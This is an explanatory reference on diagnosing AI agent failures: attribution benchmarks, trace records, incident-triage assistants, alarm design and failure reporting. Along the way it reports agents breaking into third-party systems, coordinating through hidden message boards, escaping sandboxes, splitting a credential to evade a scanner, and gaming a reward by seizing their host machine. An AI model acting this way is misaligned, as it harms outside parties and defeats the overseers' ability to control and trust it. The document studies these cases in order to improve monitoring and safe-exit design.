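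A case from the UK AI Security Institute also counts against a purely technical explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidentally open connection can't explain its actions. The model was again running without its usual cyber safeguards, so the case is weaker evidence about ordinary use.

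The evidence best supports the view that both kinds of failure were necessary, because an intrusion needed both an opening and an agent that would use it. Arguing over which was the real cause is therefore pointless, but the choice of remedy still matters. OpenAI's repair in early July closed one opening but did not make the agents less likely to look for another. Relying on better training alone would also be risky. In Anthropic's simulated version of its incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models still did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models' rates may be too high, because those models did harm only after correctly concluding that the situation was fake.

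Anthropic found no single origin for the biased reasoning, but it did find an earlier misdiagnosis that probably contributed. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle stopped it. There was weak evidence that these tasks made the model lazy, and staff found the version trained without them more usable, so Anthropic released that one. It now doubts that the tasks caused the laziness and considers leaving them out a mistake. Anthropic still does not fully understand why the biased reasoning was so severe in Mythos 5.

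### Reading intent into a fault

The opposite error is to treat a plain fault as evidence of an agent's intent. Anthropic's fourth incident could easily be misread this way. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its practice target by giving it a network address already used by another machine. It recognized that the task was now impossible and tried to end the run, then tried seven more times because a misconfiguration in Anthropic's harness prevented it from quitting.

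The agent kept working long after its target had gone because its exit was broken and it couldn't leave. Someone who saw only the continued work could easily conclude that the agent was obsessed with winning. The fault does not excuse the agent for then breaking into a third party's system and reading one person's private information without ever questioning whether it had permission. But if Anthropic had blamed a stubborn model and only retrained it, the exit would still have been broken for the next agent.

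At OpenAI, the same symptom had a very different cause. Some agents volunteered to disable their own targets as an experiment for the group, knowing they would probably fail their tasks. An evaluator who sees a target that has stopped working can't tell whether the cause was an accident or an experiment without looking at what the agent wrote and did beforehand.

Even careful investigators can mistake a name for evidence of a plan. Wijk and colleagues kept finding the word "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages and at first took it for a stage in one of the group's large projects. On their third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, which had named itself after its assigned task. Thousands of other messages showed that the agents really were working together, so the mistake did not undermine the main finding, though with less evidence it might have become the main finding.

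At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues thought it more likely that an outside process had ended the runs than that the agents had retreated in an organized way. This was partly because they had not seen the agents discussing a moment when many would run out of budget. They had not checked the ends of those transcripts, so they did not confirm the cause.

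One of Anthropic's reruns suggests a way to distinguish an agent that is unwilling to stop from one that is unable to. In the original run, the internal research model discovered that its target was gone and went on to attack a real company. Researchers restarted it from the point of that discovery, gave it a working command for ending an impossible task, and told it that using the command would carry no penalty. It quit within four turns every time.

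## Finding the cause in the agent's records

Anthropic could rerun its agents' intrusions only because it had kept the transcripts. An operator diagnosing an ordinary failure also starts from the trace, the step-by-step record of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. Finding the cause in a trace is hard, and even careful readers of the same trace often disagree about it.

### What a trace holds and omits

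According to Huo and colleagues, each step of a trace contains the agent's reasoning, its proposed action, the action it took and the result. A long task can produce a trace of more than 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any one failure.

A trace can omit events outside the agent's view, such as a harness replacing an error with an empty list. It may also lack the state of the browser and files at each step, which an investigator needs to rerun the task from the middle. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) couldn't replay the failures in two public collections from message logs alone, so they had to run the tasks again and collect new failures.

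The usual attribution task is to identify the earliest decisive error in a run by naming one agent and one step. An error is decisive if the run would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step. The corrected run never happened, so a trace can make it plausible that an error was decisive but can't prove it.

### One failed run with three suspects

*Diagnosing with Insights* describes a failed run by a team of agents. One agent, the Orchestrator, gave instructions, and another, the WebSurfer, browsed the web. They needed a list of series with details such as number of seasons and ratings.

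At step 4, the WebSurfer opened a page of search results but extracted none of this information. The system still recorded progress. By steps 11 and 15, the WebSurfer was repeatedly clicking the same page and getting the same view. The system detected the loop and the Orchestrator sent clearer instructions, but the clicking continued. The run ended with a "bad request" error when a content filter blocked one of the Orchestrator's requests.

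An operator who reads only the last line will suspect the filter. The human annotators who labelled this run chose step 4. *Diagnosing with Insights* argues that the loop mattered more, because opening a results page is a normal way to start and the agents could still have recovered. Each diagnosis calls for a different repair, and an operator can't tell from the trace which one would have prevented the failure.

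### The Who&When benchmark

This run comes from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs, each labelled with the agent and step responsible. An algorithm generated the agent teams in 126 of the runs, and people built the teams by hand in the other 58. Several annotators reviewed the logs independently, then settled their differences by discussion. Ma and colleagues report that annotators were uncertain about 15–30% of cases and at first disagreed on about 20%. Under the guidelines, they had to name one agent even if none had made an obvious mistake, so the final labels look more certain than the annotators were.

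The table gives the original scores for a model that read the whole log at once and knew the correct answer to the task.

| | Hand-built teams | Algorithm-generated teams |
|---|---|---|
| Right agent, random guess | 12% | 29% |
| Right agent, AI model | 55% | 54% |
| Right step, random guess | 4% | 19% |
| Right step, AI model | 5% | 12.5% |

On the algorithm-generated teams, the model was worse than chance at finding the step. Ma and colleagues found that this was partly because the logs had no step numbers, so the model had to count. In 14% to 21% of cases, it named a step beyond the end of the log.

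The first scores partly measured how well GPT-4o could count steps. In the re-test on the hand-built teams, numbering the steps raised its accuracy from 6% to 21%, and adding a reminder of the annotators' guidelines raised it to 24%. On the algorithm-generated teams, numbering raised accuracy from 15% to 40%, but adding the reminder lowered it to 35%.

### Results in 2026

In September 2026, *Diagnosing with Insights* introduced AgentScope, a system that divides diagnosis into smaller questions. It converts the trace into a graph of steps, then checks for ten types of failure, such as an action that doesn't match the reasoning before it. Finally, it picks the failure that best explains the outcome.

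AgentScope found the exact step in 22% to 26% of the hand-built cases and 25% to 38% of the algorithm-generated ones, depending on the model. It clearly beat the benchmark's original methods with GPT-4o and did about as well as the better one with GPT-5.1.

AgentScope compares less well with the numbered prompt from *DoVer*. With GPT-4o and the correct answers supplied, the prompt scored 24% on the hand-built cases, compared with AgentScope's 26%, and 35% to 40% on the others, compared with AgentScope's 32%. AgentScope links each suspected failure to evidence, which helps a person check it. But on Who&When it shows no clear advantage in accuracy over asking a model a single question about a well-formatted log. AgentScope also needed 242 model calls and about 12 minutes for a run of 120 steps.

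AgentScope's lead was much larger on AgentErrata, a set of 303 runs that the same team made by inserting failures into successful runs. It found the exact step in 28% to 35% of cases, while the original whole-log method never exceeded 4%. However, the inserted failures came from the same ten types that AgentScope checks for, which probably helped it.

Some published scores are far higher because any answer within three steps of the labeled step counts as correct. Under that rule, even the original whole-log method reached 79% with GPT-5.1 on the algorithm-generated teams. A random guess finds the right step 19% of the time in these runs, which suggests that a typical run has only five or six steps, so guessing the middle step would nearly always count as correct.

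The models in these tests are at least about a year old, so current ones may do better. But GPT-5.1 did not consistently beat the older GPT-4o, which suggests that general ability isn't the only obstacle.

### Runs with no single decisive step

Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 Who&When cases and judged the label uncertain in 14, some for more than one reason. In nine, the agents had tried several strategies in one run, and each attempt could have its own decisive error. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. In five, two agents shared the fault. For example, an Orchestrator told the WebSurfer to click a control that did not exist, and the WebSurfer clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem.

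GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the 15 clearer cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 44% and 24%. The sample is small, and the reviewers had compared the labels with the models' answers, so they may have looked harder at labels that didn't match. Still, if even a quarter of the labels are doubtful, a perfect score on the benchmark would mean little, because a tool can lose marks for finding a real error.

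### Changing a step and running the task again

DoVer, the system that Ma and colleagues built, treats an attribution as a hypothesis and tests it:

1. A model splits the log into separate attempts, starting a new one wherever the agents made a new plan.
2. For each attempt, it names a suspected step and writes a corrected instruction or plan.
3. The harness restores the saved state from just before that step and continues with the correction.
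4. It repeats this three times, because agents vary from run to run.

The hypothesis counts as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents carry out the correction in at least two reruns but make little or no progress. Partial progress falls into a middle category, and any other result is inconclusive.

One task was to find when a particular train was due to arrive. The model reading the log attributed the failure to the WebSurfer not finding a data file, so the correction was an instruction to open that file. The WebSurfer had already opened it, and the run still failed when it followed the instruction. This refuted an explanation that someone reading the log might have accepted.

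| Source of the tasks | Attempts tested | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

Many tests were inconclusive because the agents couldn't do what the correction asked. In one, the WebSurfer was supposed to jump to the bottom of an article, but it had no tool for this and scrolled down one page instead. After Ma and colleagues added the tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve three cases that had been inconclusive. Rewording the instructions could not have fixed these cases because the agents lacked the necessary abilities.

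A successful rerun with a correction is stronger evidence than a reading of the log, but a rerun can also succeed by chance. If an unchanged run has a 20% chance of succeeding from a given point, at least two of three reruns will succeed about 10% of the time even if the correction does nothing. If the chance is 30%, that rises to 22%. DoVer's progress measure compares each rerun with the original failure, which doesn't rule out chance. A better test would compare the corrected reruns with an equal number of reruns from the same point without the correction.

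Success also shows only that the correction was enough to rescue the run. A very clear instruction can let an agent succeed despite a fault elsewhere. That may satisfy an operator who needs a working agent, but an investigator still has to determine what went wrong.

Reruns can also do harm. An agent that pays suppliers would pay them again unless the rerun used a copy of the outside system or recorded replies from it. Huo and colleagues note that current testing frameworks give limited support for replaying failures.

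### What each method can prove

| Method | What a positive result supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the log | The step is a plausible suspect | A good story can fit the log and still be wrong |
| Comparing many runs statistically | The step is more common in failed runs | A consequence of failure can look like its cause |
| Using a model trained on failed runs | The run resembles known failures | The model can learn bad labels and miss new kinds of failure |
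| Changing the step and rerunning | The change can rescue the run | Luck, or a hint that avoids the real fault |

Suppose agents retry a download in nine of ten failed runs and one of ten successful ones. A statistical method would rank the retry as highly suspicious, but agents retry because the first download failed, so removing the retry would make things worse.

A quick method can pick out likely causes, and a rerun can test them. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowFixer, which does this for workflows that people build by connecting ready-made components. FlowFixer ranks each component by how many expected behaviours it violates and how early it comes in the workflow, then proposes repairs and runs the most promising ones. It repaired 71.3% of the failures in the study. Results could be much worse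 for free-running agents like those in Who&When, which have no fixed layout to inspect. The ranking also assumes that causes come early, because it gives extra weight to early components.

### Debugging tools for people

AGDebugger lets a developer rewind a multi-agent run, edit a message and continue from there. It shows the different versions of the run in a branching diagram. DoVer automates the same process using an adapted copy of AGDebugger.

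*InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that compares several runs of one task. A developer used it on five runs in which agents tried to rebalance an investment portfolio and none finished. The tool divided the runs into milestones, such as finding a share price. Some agents got stuck repeating web searches, while more successful ones wrote a script to fetch the data. The raw log then showed that websites had blocked the stuck agents with a reCAPTCHA, a test that keeps out automated visitors. The searches had raised no explicit error, so someone reading a single log could have concluded that the agent was bad at searching.

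That developer had helped shape the design of InconLens. Yan and colleagues also ran sessions of about 70 minutes with five people who had no part in its design. Each completed five tasks using the same portfolio case. They found the tool useful, and one said that comparing logs by hand used to take hours. They rated the mental demand at an average of 2.8 on a seven-point scale.

The tasks in the InconLens study led participants through the tool's own screens, and the researchers collected only interviews and workload ratings. These show that experienced developers can use InconLens, but not that they diagnose failures more accurately with it. The lack of accuracy data matters because the display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested made people more confident in wrong answers.

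### AI assistants that investigate incidents

Operators increasingly hand the first investigation to another agent. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the team behind Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS), does this for its own service. When an alarm opens a ticket, the team's system starts an agent session that searches logs and follows written playbooks for known problems. The agent only reads data in 96.9% of its tool calls.

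One alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when a model's responses were stalling partway through. The agent posted its findings 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. Somarouthu calls the diagnosis defensible, but it left two possible causes, a bug in production or a problem with adding capacity. Each required a different action, and the on-call engineer had to choose. The agent was still useful at that hour because it narrowed the search quickly and was open about what remained uncertain.

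This account is first-hand, but it comes from a team that sells the product and chose which incidents to describe. Other vendors also emphasize speed. AWS advertises investigations up to 80% faster with its DevOps Agent. Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* reports that in one incident, the company's assistant took 8 minutes to find a cause that took an engineer 28.

In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, is more cautious, describing Claude as excellent at searching logs but still struggling to tell causation from correlation. This assessment deserves some weight because Anthropic has an interest in saying the opposite. The attribution benchmark results are consistent with it, since models named the exact step in fewer than half of cases. But in those benchmarks, the model can only read the finished log of a failed agent run. An assistant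 in a live incident may do better because it can run new queries to test its ideas.

### When the assistant is confidently wrong

How accurate an assistant needs to be depends on how soon people notice its mistakes. Suppose Grafana's times of 8 and 28 minutes apply, and the engineer still needs the full 28 minutes after a wrong diagnosis. If the engineer rejects wrong diagnoses at once, the assistant saves time on average when it is right more than 29% of the time. If each wrong diagnosis first leads to an hour of useless repairs, the assistant has to be right more than 77% of the time.

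Automation bias makes the second situation more likely, because a finished report with evidence attached is easy to accept. The Kiro agent links each claim to the query behind it. The link lets the engineer confirm that the data are real, but it doesn't show that the conclusion follows from them. For difficult judgements, the system also asks models from three companies and collects more evidence if they disagree. This is a sensible check, but all three could make the same mistake if they are given the same misleading log.

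A wrong conclusion can also persist after the incident. The Kiro system stores corrections and adds them to every later session, so a mistaken one affects each session until someone removes it. Somarouthu acknowledges that the system once accepted whatever text was pending as a lesson, and so stored and reused some wrong ones.

The risks grow when an assistant can make changes as well as read. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, responds to a proposal that agents should handle incidents first and call a person only when they are stuck. Hochstein expects this to work in many cases, but predicts that agents will eventually face an incident they can't solve and make it worse by trying to repair it. People will then arrive late and have to untangle the original fault from the agents' changes, and they may also have to counteract agents that are still making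 changes.

Hochstein bases this prediction mainly on an OpenAI talk about the Hugging Face intrusion, in which agents pursued their goals in ways people would not have expected. The prediction is also plausible because the incidents that reach people will be the ones the agents found hardest. Giving an assistant read-only access prevents most of this harm, but it also rules out the automatic repairs that make the proposal attractive.

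Google's *AI in SRE* argues that trying to preserve manual intervention skills that don't scale is counterproductive, and that engineers should instead design the limits agents work within. If Hochstein is right, the few incidents that still need those skills will also be the worst.

### The records an investigator needs

Each kind of record lets an investigator rule out different explanations.

| Record | Question it can answer |
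|---|---|
| The exact text sent to the model at each step | Did the harness remove or add anything? |
| Raw tool replies with their original status | Did the agent see the error? |
| The model, settings and harness version for each request | Did the product change between a good run and a bad one? |
| Saved state before important actions | Does changing a suspected step rescue the run? |
| The outside system's own log, which the agent can't edit | What actually took effect? |
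| Times of every approval, restart and change, by people or agents | Who changed the system during the incident? |
| A sample of successful runs | Is the suspicious step also common when nothing goes wrong? |

These records are much more useful if they share an identifier for each request. In another Kiro incident, errors seemed to affect a whole model. The agent matched each error to the record of where the service had sent that request, and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two isolated groups of servers. The other groups had none. Without a shared identifier, the team could not have connected the two logs.

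Google also wants strict visibility into agents' reasoning, which can supply leads but not proof.

Storing the text is usually affordable. At about four characters per token, a run of 100,000 tokens takes roughly 400 kilobytes, so 10,000 such runs a day would need about 4 gigabytes. Screenshots and saved states take far more space, so an operator might keep them only for actions that are hard to undo. Privacy is often the harder problem, because a complete trace can contain customers' messages, files and passwords.

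The records are also useful after an investigation ends. Several products already let developers inspect traces, but Huo and colleagues observe that developers rarely turn what they check into automated tests. Without such a test, the next person to see the same failure may have to diagnose it from the beginning.

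## Designing failure signals and responses

Operators could avoid much of the work of reading traces if agents and their tools reported failures more clearly. Two rules cover most of what a clear report needs. Causes that call for different actions should produce different signals, and a signal should report a measured state, not the command that was supposed to produce it. The warning horn on the Helios flight broke the first rule, and the valve light at Three Mile Island broke the second.

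The first rule doesn't require a separate signal for every cause. Suppose a tool returns "unavailable" both during an outage (70% of cases) and when the agent lacks a permission (30%). The table shows invented figures for how many minutes an operator loses with each response.

| Response | Outage | Missing permission | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 10 | 60 | 25 |
| Always ask for access | 30 | 15 | 25.5 |
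| Separate signals, right response to each | 10 | 15 | 11.5 |

Separate signals would save 13.5 minutes per failure. But if the tool had two kinds of outage and the operator should wait in both, giving each its own signal would save no time and would add another message to learn.

Developers can easily build a tool that mistakenly reports a command as a result. The HTTP status code 202, for example, means that a server has accepted a request but may not have carried it out yet. A tool that turns this code into "email sent" makes this mistake. "The mail server accepted the message at 14:02" is accurate and lets the operator know that delivery hasn't been checked. Checking the result takes an extra request, and the records may lag, so it makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo.

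### What hospitals learned from alarm sounds

Hospital alarms show how signals with different meanings can sound too alike. The 2006 and 2012 versions of IEC 60601-1-8, an international safety standard for medical devices, specified eight short melodies. One was a general alarm, and the others indicated particular problems, such as those with oxygen or temperature, or a power failure. Each had a high-priority and a medium-priority version. *Re-Sounding Alarms* (Foley, Anderson and Schutz, 2020) reports that the melodies shared a rhythm, a starting note and a range of one octave. The temperature alarm began C-D-E, and the cardiovascular alarm began C-E-G.

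Wee (2014), in *A Human Factors Evaluation of Auditory Displays in Medical Electrical Equipment*, spent two days teaching 22 nurses to identify 16 alarm melodies. One nurse met the target of naming all 16 correctly in two consecutive rounds, and five others had one perfect round. On the second day, average accuracy was 84% among the eight nurses with formal musical training and 45% among the other 14. The memory aids supplied with the melodies made no measurable difference. The nurses took part during or after a shift and reported being tired, which may have lowered their scores, but nurses also hear real alarms when tired.

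People with and without musical training mixed up the same two alarms, cardiovascular and temperature, so the mistakes were largely due to the sounds.

People identify alarms much more accurately when the sounds resemble their meaning. In *The recognizability and localizability of auditory alarms*, Edworthy, Reid and colleagues gave 194 students and members of the public one of five sets of sounds each to learn. Two of the sets used auditory icons, everyday sounds such as drumming for a heart problem or a shaken pillbox for a drug problem. After hearing each sound with its name once, people identified about 80% of the icons correctly in the first round. Except for the general alarm, every standard melody did worse than every sound in the other four sets.

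Another set of alarm sounds copied the rhythm of each alarm's name, which created a new source of confusion. The "power down" alarm was hard to recognize, perhaps because "perfusion" and "oxygen" also have three syllables.

Auditory icons also helped professionals. In *Auditory icon alarms are more accurately and quickly identified* (2018), 20 anesthesia providers worked in a simulated intensive care unit. Those who heard icons identified 88% of the alarms, compared with 43% for those who heard standard alarms. Accuracy therefore roughly doubled, although the paper describes the icon group as 26 times more likely to be right, which is an odds ratio. Average response time fell from 15 to 12 seconds.

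The advantage of icons over tones is smaller when there are few sounds to tell apart. *Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios* (Edworthy, Talbot and Martin, 2025) tested 83 volunteers on only three alarms while they did a memory task. They averaged about 10.7 with icons and 9.6 with tones. The standard has recommended icons since 2020, but manufacturers appear slow to adopt them. Edworthy led the research behind that change and so has a stake in its success.

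These accuracy figures don't apply to agents, because operators mostly read messages such as "permission denied", which they don't have to memorize. But some agent signals, like the melodies, have to be learned. The stop reason "refusal" can come from a classifier outside the model, and "end_turn" can accompany either a finished answer or a blocked one. Operators can understand plain labels such as "blocked by the provider's safety filter" without this training.

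An alarm doesn't always have to identify the cause. Edworthy, Meredith and colleagues (2013), in *Learning medical alarms whilst performing other tasks*, point out that a sound may only need to bring a clinician to the right machine, where they can learn the rest from the screen and the patient. Likewise, "run stopped" is an adequate notification if it opens a precise record.

Many hospital devices use the general alarm for everything, so a clinician who hears it twice can't tell whether the first problem is continuing or a second one has begun. An agent's operator who sees two identical "tool failed" messages has the same problem. Giving each failure its own identifier, and reusing it when the same failure repeats, would let the operator tell the two cases apart.

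### Alarms that require a response

The main alarm-management standards for industrial plants, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, define an alarm as a sign of an abnormal condition that requires a timely response, so a message that requires no response belongs in a log.

Plants needed this rule once alarms became easy to add. On older control panels, every alarm took up space and needed its own wiring, so engineers had to choose which ones mattered. Computers removed that limit, and installers began setting alarms out of habit, for example at 20% and 80% of every instrument's range. Agent software also lacks that limit, since a new notification may take one line of code.

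Hospitals show the possible harm from false alarms. Edworthy and colleagues noted in 2013 that the US Food and Drug Administration had received 566 reports of patient deaths related to monitor alarms between 2005 and 2008. Some of those deaths may not have involved false alarms.

To apply the rule to agents, a developer can write down for each alarm what the operator should do, how soon, and what will happen if they don't. A run waiting for approval warrants an alarm because it can't continue without an answer. A failed call that succeeded on the second try should go in the log, since the operator doesn't need to do anything about it.

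A common guideline for industrial plants is that each operator should get no more than about one alarm every ten minutes. At that rate, an operator supervising 20 agents could accept one alarm from each agent every 200 minutes. Even that is probably too many, because finding out why an agent failed often takes longer than ten minutes.

The rule can also hide weak warnings that matter in combination. A single agent writing an odd file to a shared server needs no response, but hundreds doing so might need one. The log therefore has to record events that don't trigger alarms, and a pattern across many entries should be able to trigger an alarm.

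### What current standards can express

A failure may pass through several layers of software before it reaches the operator, and each layer describes errors in its own way.

Programs use gRPC to call one another over a network. Its error codes partly separate failures by how the caller should respond. UNAVAILABLE means the caller can usually retry the same call. ABORTED means it should restart the larger operation, and FAILED_PRECONDITION means it should not retry until someone has fixed the underlying state. But DEADLINE_EXCEEDED, the code for a timeout, can arrive even if the operation succeeded.

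HTTP has separate status codes for a forbidden request (403) and a temporarily unavailable service (503), and a server can specify how long to wait before retrying. It also lets a server return "not found" (404) to hide the existence of something the caller isn't allowed to see. An operator who sees that 404 could therefore spend time looking for a missing file when the agent lacks permission to access it.

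The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, separates protocol errors, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist, from errors that occur while a tool runs. The second kind comes back as a normal result with the field "isError" set to true, so the model can read the message and try something else. MCP has no standard codes for why a tool failed, so a missing permission and a crash may differ only in the wording of the error message. The November 2025 version of the protocol added experimental support for long-running tasks, including a state for tasks that need input.

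Version 1.0 of Agent2Agent, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, has separate states for tasks that are in progress, need input, need authentication, have failed or have finished. But it uses the same "rejected" state whether an agent can't do a task or won't, and an operator may need to know which.

OpenTelemetry sets common names for the data in traces. Its conventions for generative AI, which were only a draft in 2025, include fields for the model requested and the model that answered, so a trace can show whether they differ. Traces can also show whether output stopped at a length limit or a content filter. But OpenTelemetry can't recover an error that the harness discarded, and software usually exports the record of an operation only when it ends, so a call that hangs may leave no record.

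| Ambiguity | gRPC | HTTP | MCP | Agent2Agent | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow or stopped? | No | No | Partly (progress messages) | Partly ("working") | No |
| Did the action take effect before the timeout? | No | No | No | No | No |
| Is a repeat safe? | Partly (retry advice) | Partly (idempotent methods) | Partly (a hint from the tool's author) | Partly (message IDs) | No |
| Missing permission or broken tool? | Yes | Mostly | Only in the wording | Partly (authentication) | Partly (error type) |
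| Waiting for a person? | No | No | Yes (experimental) | Yes | No |
| Length limit or safeguard block? | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Model unwilling or unable? | No | No | No | No | No |
| Success claimed or verified? | No | No | No | No | No |

The table covers only standard fields, and developers can add their own details to any of the five. Still, none of the five has a standard way to report whether an action took effect before a timeout, or whether anyone has verified a reported success. These gaps lead to some of the most harmful mistakes, such as paying a supplier twice.

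### A minimal failure record

Operators could settle most of these ambiguities if they knew what stopped, who or what stopped it, whether there were outside effects, and whether a retry is safe. The record below is this reference's own synthesis. It isn't part of any standard, and nobody has tested whether it improves diagnosis.

| Field | Allowed values | Example: payment timeout | Example: block during a task |
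|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Model call, tool call, harness or whole run | The wait for the bank's reply | A model call at step 14 |
| Who or what stopped it | Model, safeguard, permission check, limit, outside service, person or unknown | The harness's 30-second limit | The provider's classifier |
| Outside effects | None, a list, or unknown | Unknown; the request was sent | Two files changed, at steps 6 and 9 |
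| Is a retry safe? | Yes, on conditions, no, or unknown | Only with the original key, before it expires | Yes, but the same content will probably trigger another block |

The harness should fill in the failure record from its logs, because the model may be unable to identify why it stopped. Each entry should show whether the harness measured it, inferred it or took it from the model's account. Software can then reject contradictory records, such as one that lists a payment's outside effects as unknown but marks an unconditional retry as safe.

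"Unknown" has to be an allowed value. Without it, a harness that never received the bank's reply would have to enter "none" or "paid", and either could be false. An "unknown" also shows that the first step is to look for the payment.

The third field will be the hardest to fill in for coding agents, because a shell command can change almost anything, while a payment tool has one obvious outside effect. If nearly every record from a coding agent contains "unknown", operators will learn to ignore it, as they do with frequent false alarms. Running the agent in a container and comparing its files before and after each command would show which files changed, but not whether the command sent a message over the network.

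Developers could report failures through existing protocols. HTTP has a standard format for error details that accepts extra fields, and an MCP tool can return structured data along with its text.

### Letting an agent report that a task is impossible

A failure record is useful only if the agent stops, and some agents in the 2026 incidents kept going on tasks they had no legitimate way to finish. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as a key driver of the agents' behaviour. Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of ExploitGym but were about 47 times as likely as the others to come up on the agents' message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board, so giving an agent longer to work on an impossible task can add risk without any added chance of success.

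The pattern began earlier, in training. On 8 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive but had no internet access, which made the task unintentionally impossible. The agent kept trying and eventually attempted to get online through the company's package server. Four days later, another agent needed a database file it couldn't reach and left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. The note accurately reported the failure, but it went to other agents instead of the staff who could have supplied the file or withdrawn the task.

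Persistence also removes a signal that operators used to get automatically. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that earlier models would stop and return to the user when they reached a sandbox limit. OpenAI told a newer model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's rules called for a submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then submitted its work publicly. If it had reported the conflict, someone could have resolved it in one sentence.

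Training can teach agents to work around a broken task instead of reporting it. In one OpenAI task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that reward agents for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

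The harness also has to act on an agent's signal to end its task. According to Anthropic, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sent the right signal, but a harness fault lost it and kept the task from ending. The agent first looked for other permitted ways to reach its target. It later broke into a third party's system, and the session ended when it ran out of tokens.

A failed attempt to abort should therefore alert a person through a channel separate from the broken command. Evaluators can also test the abort command before each evaluation by giving the agent a plainly impossible task. Anthropic has since added a practice hacking task with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests, though that task is meant to show how the model behaves.

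If agents can easily report a task as impossible, they may give up on tasks they could have finished. Suppose an agent reports 90% of impossible tasks and 10% of possible tasks as impossible. If 22% of tasks are impossible, about 72% of those reports will be correct. If only 2% are impossible, which may be closer to ordinary work, about 16% will be correct. Anthropic had a similar worry when it left out the training tasks that rewarded Mythos 5 for accepting failure.

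Requiring the agent to name the obstacle makes these reports much easier to check, and it also points to the right response.

| Obstacle reported | Check | Response if confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| A file or service is missing | Try to open it without the agent | Supply it or withdraw the task |
| The task needs access the agent lacks | Compare the task with the agent's permissions | Decide whether to grant it |
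| Instructions conflict | Read both instructions | Choose one |
| The agent has run out of ideas | Try another model or a person | Reassign the task or accept the failure |

The last row is the weakest kind of report, since it describes the agent and not the task.

### Acting before the cause is known

Even good signals will leave some causes uncertain, and operators sometimes have to act before they can identify the cause. Nuclear plants in the United States faced the same problem after Three Mile Island. Each of their older emergency procedures covered a particular accident, so a crew had to identify the accident before choosing a procedure, and would follow the wrong one if its diagnosis was wrong.

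Regulators then had plants adopt symptom-based procedures, which direct crews to protect the plant's essential functions whatever has gone wrong. At plants designed by Westinghouse, crews check six functions in order of priority, starting with whether the nuclear reaction has stopped and whether the core is getting enough cooling. Such a check could have led the crew at Three Mile Island to restore the cooling water even while they believed the system was too full.

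The newer procedures didn't abolish diagnosis. Crews still use instructions for a particular accident when they can identify one, but they keep checking the essential functions in case they are wrong. A version for agents might have five steps. This is an adaptation that nobody has tested:

1. Pause the agent before its next tool call, and turn off automatic retries.
2. Suspend any access that could do serious harm, such as payment or production credentials.
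3. Copy the records and working state that a restart would erase.
4. List the outside actions that may still be in progress.
5. Diagnose the failure, then resume, repair or end the run.

If an attacker may be controlling the agent, operators should change the order and suspend its access first, because pausing the harness doesn't stop programs the agent has already started.

Such a procedure takes time to write and practise, and it makes operators treat many harmless failures as serious. It can also keep a system safe without repairing it, as when an operator follows the procedure by pausing and resuming the same failing run every day.

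A pause is usually safer than a restart because the operator can undo it. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model checks the whole run, since each step can seem acceptable on its own. In one case, a scanner blocked the agent from using a login credential, so the agent split the credential into two pieces and rejoined them later. When the monitor flags behavior like this, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work if the alarm was false.

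OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. One missed case shows why reversibility matters. An agent whose commands kept hanging issued an instruction to kill every process it was allowed to kill. The instruction timed out before it ran, but if it had worked, it could have destroyed healthy work along with whatever was stuck.

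OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has been adjusting it to interrupt people less. An unnecessary pause at midnight can leave an agent idle until morning. Pausing can also cause new failures, because login sessions expire and other programs may be waiting for the agent to release a file.

**Preserving evidence.** A restart often destroys the best evidence of why it was needed. Copying that evidence helps prevent a repeat only if someone reads it before the restart. When OpenAI took its compromised package server offline on 5 July, it preserved the server's storage. The rebuild then cleared the agents' message board from the live system, but by 8 July agents had created a new one by writing messages in folder names. Investigators later found the saved storage valuable, but the people restarting the evaluations got no warning from it.

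Copying also prolongs the outage, and the copies may contain passwords and customers' data. If copying adds five minutes to every restart and proves useful once in 50 restarts, it must save more than 250 minutes that one time to be worthwhile. A saving that large is plausible for a recurring fault, but not for a run that anyone can easily repeat. Copying should never delay cutting off an agent that is still doing harm.

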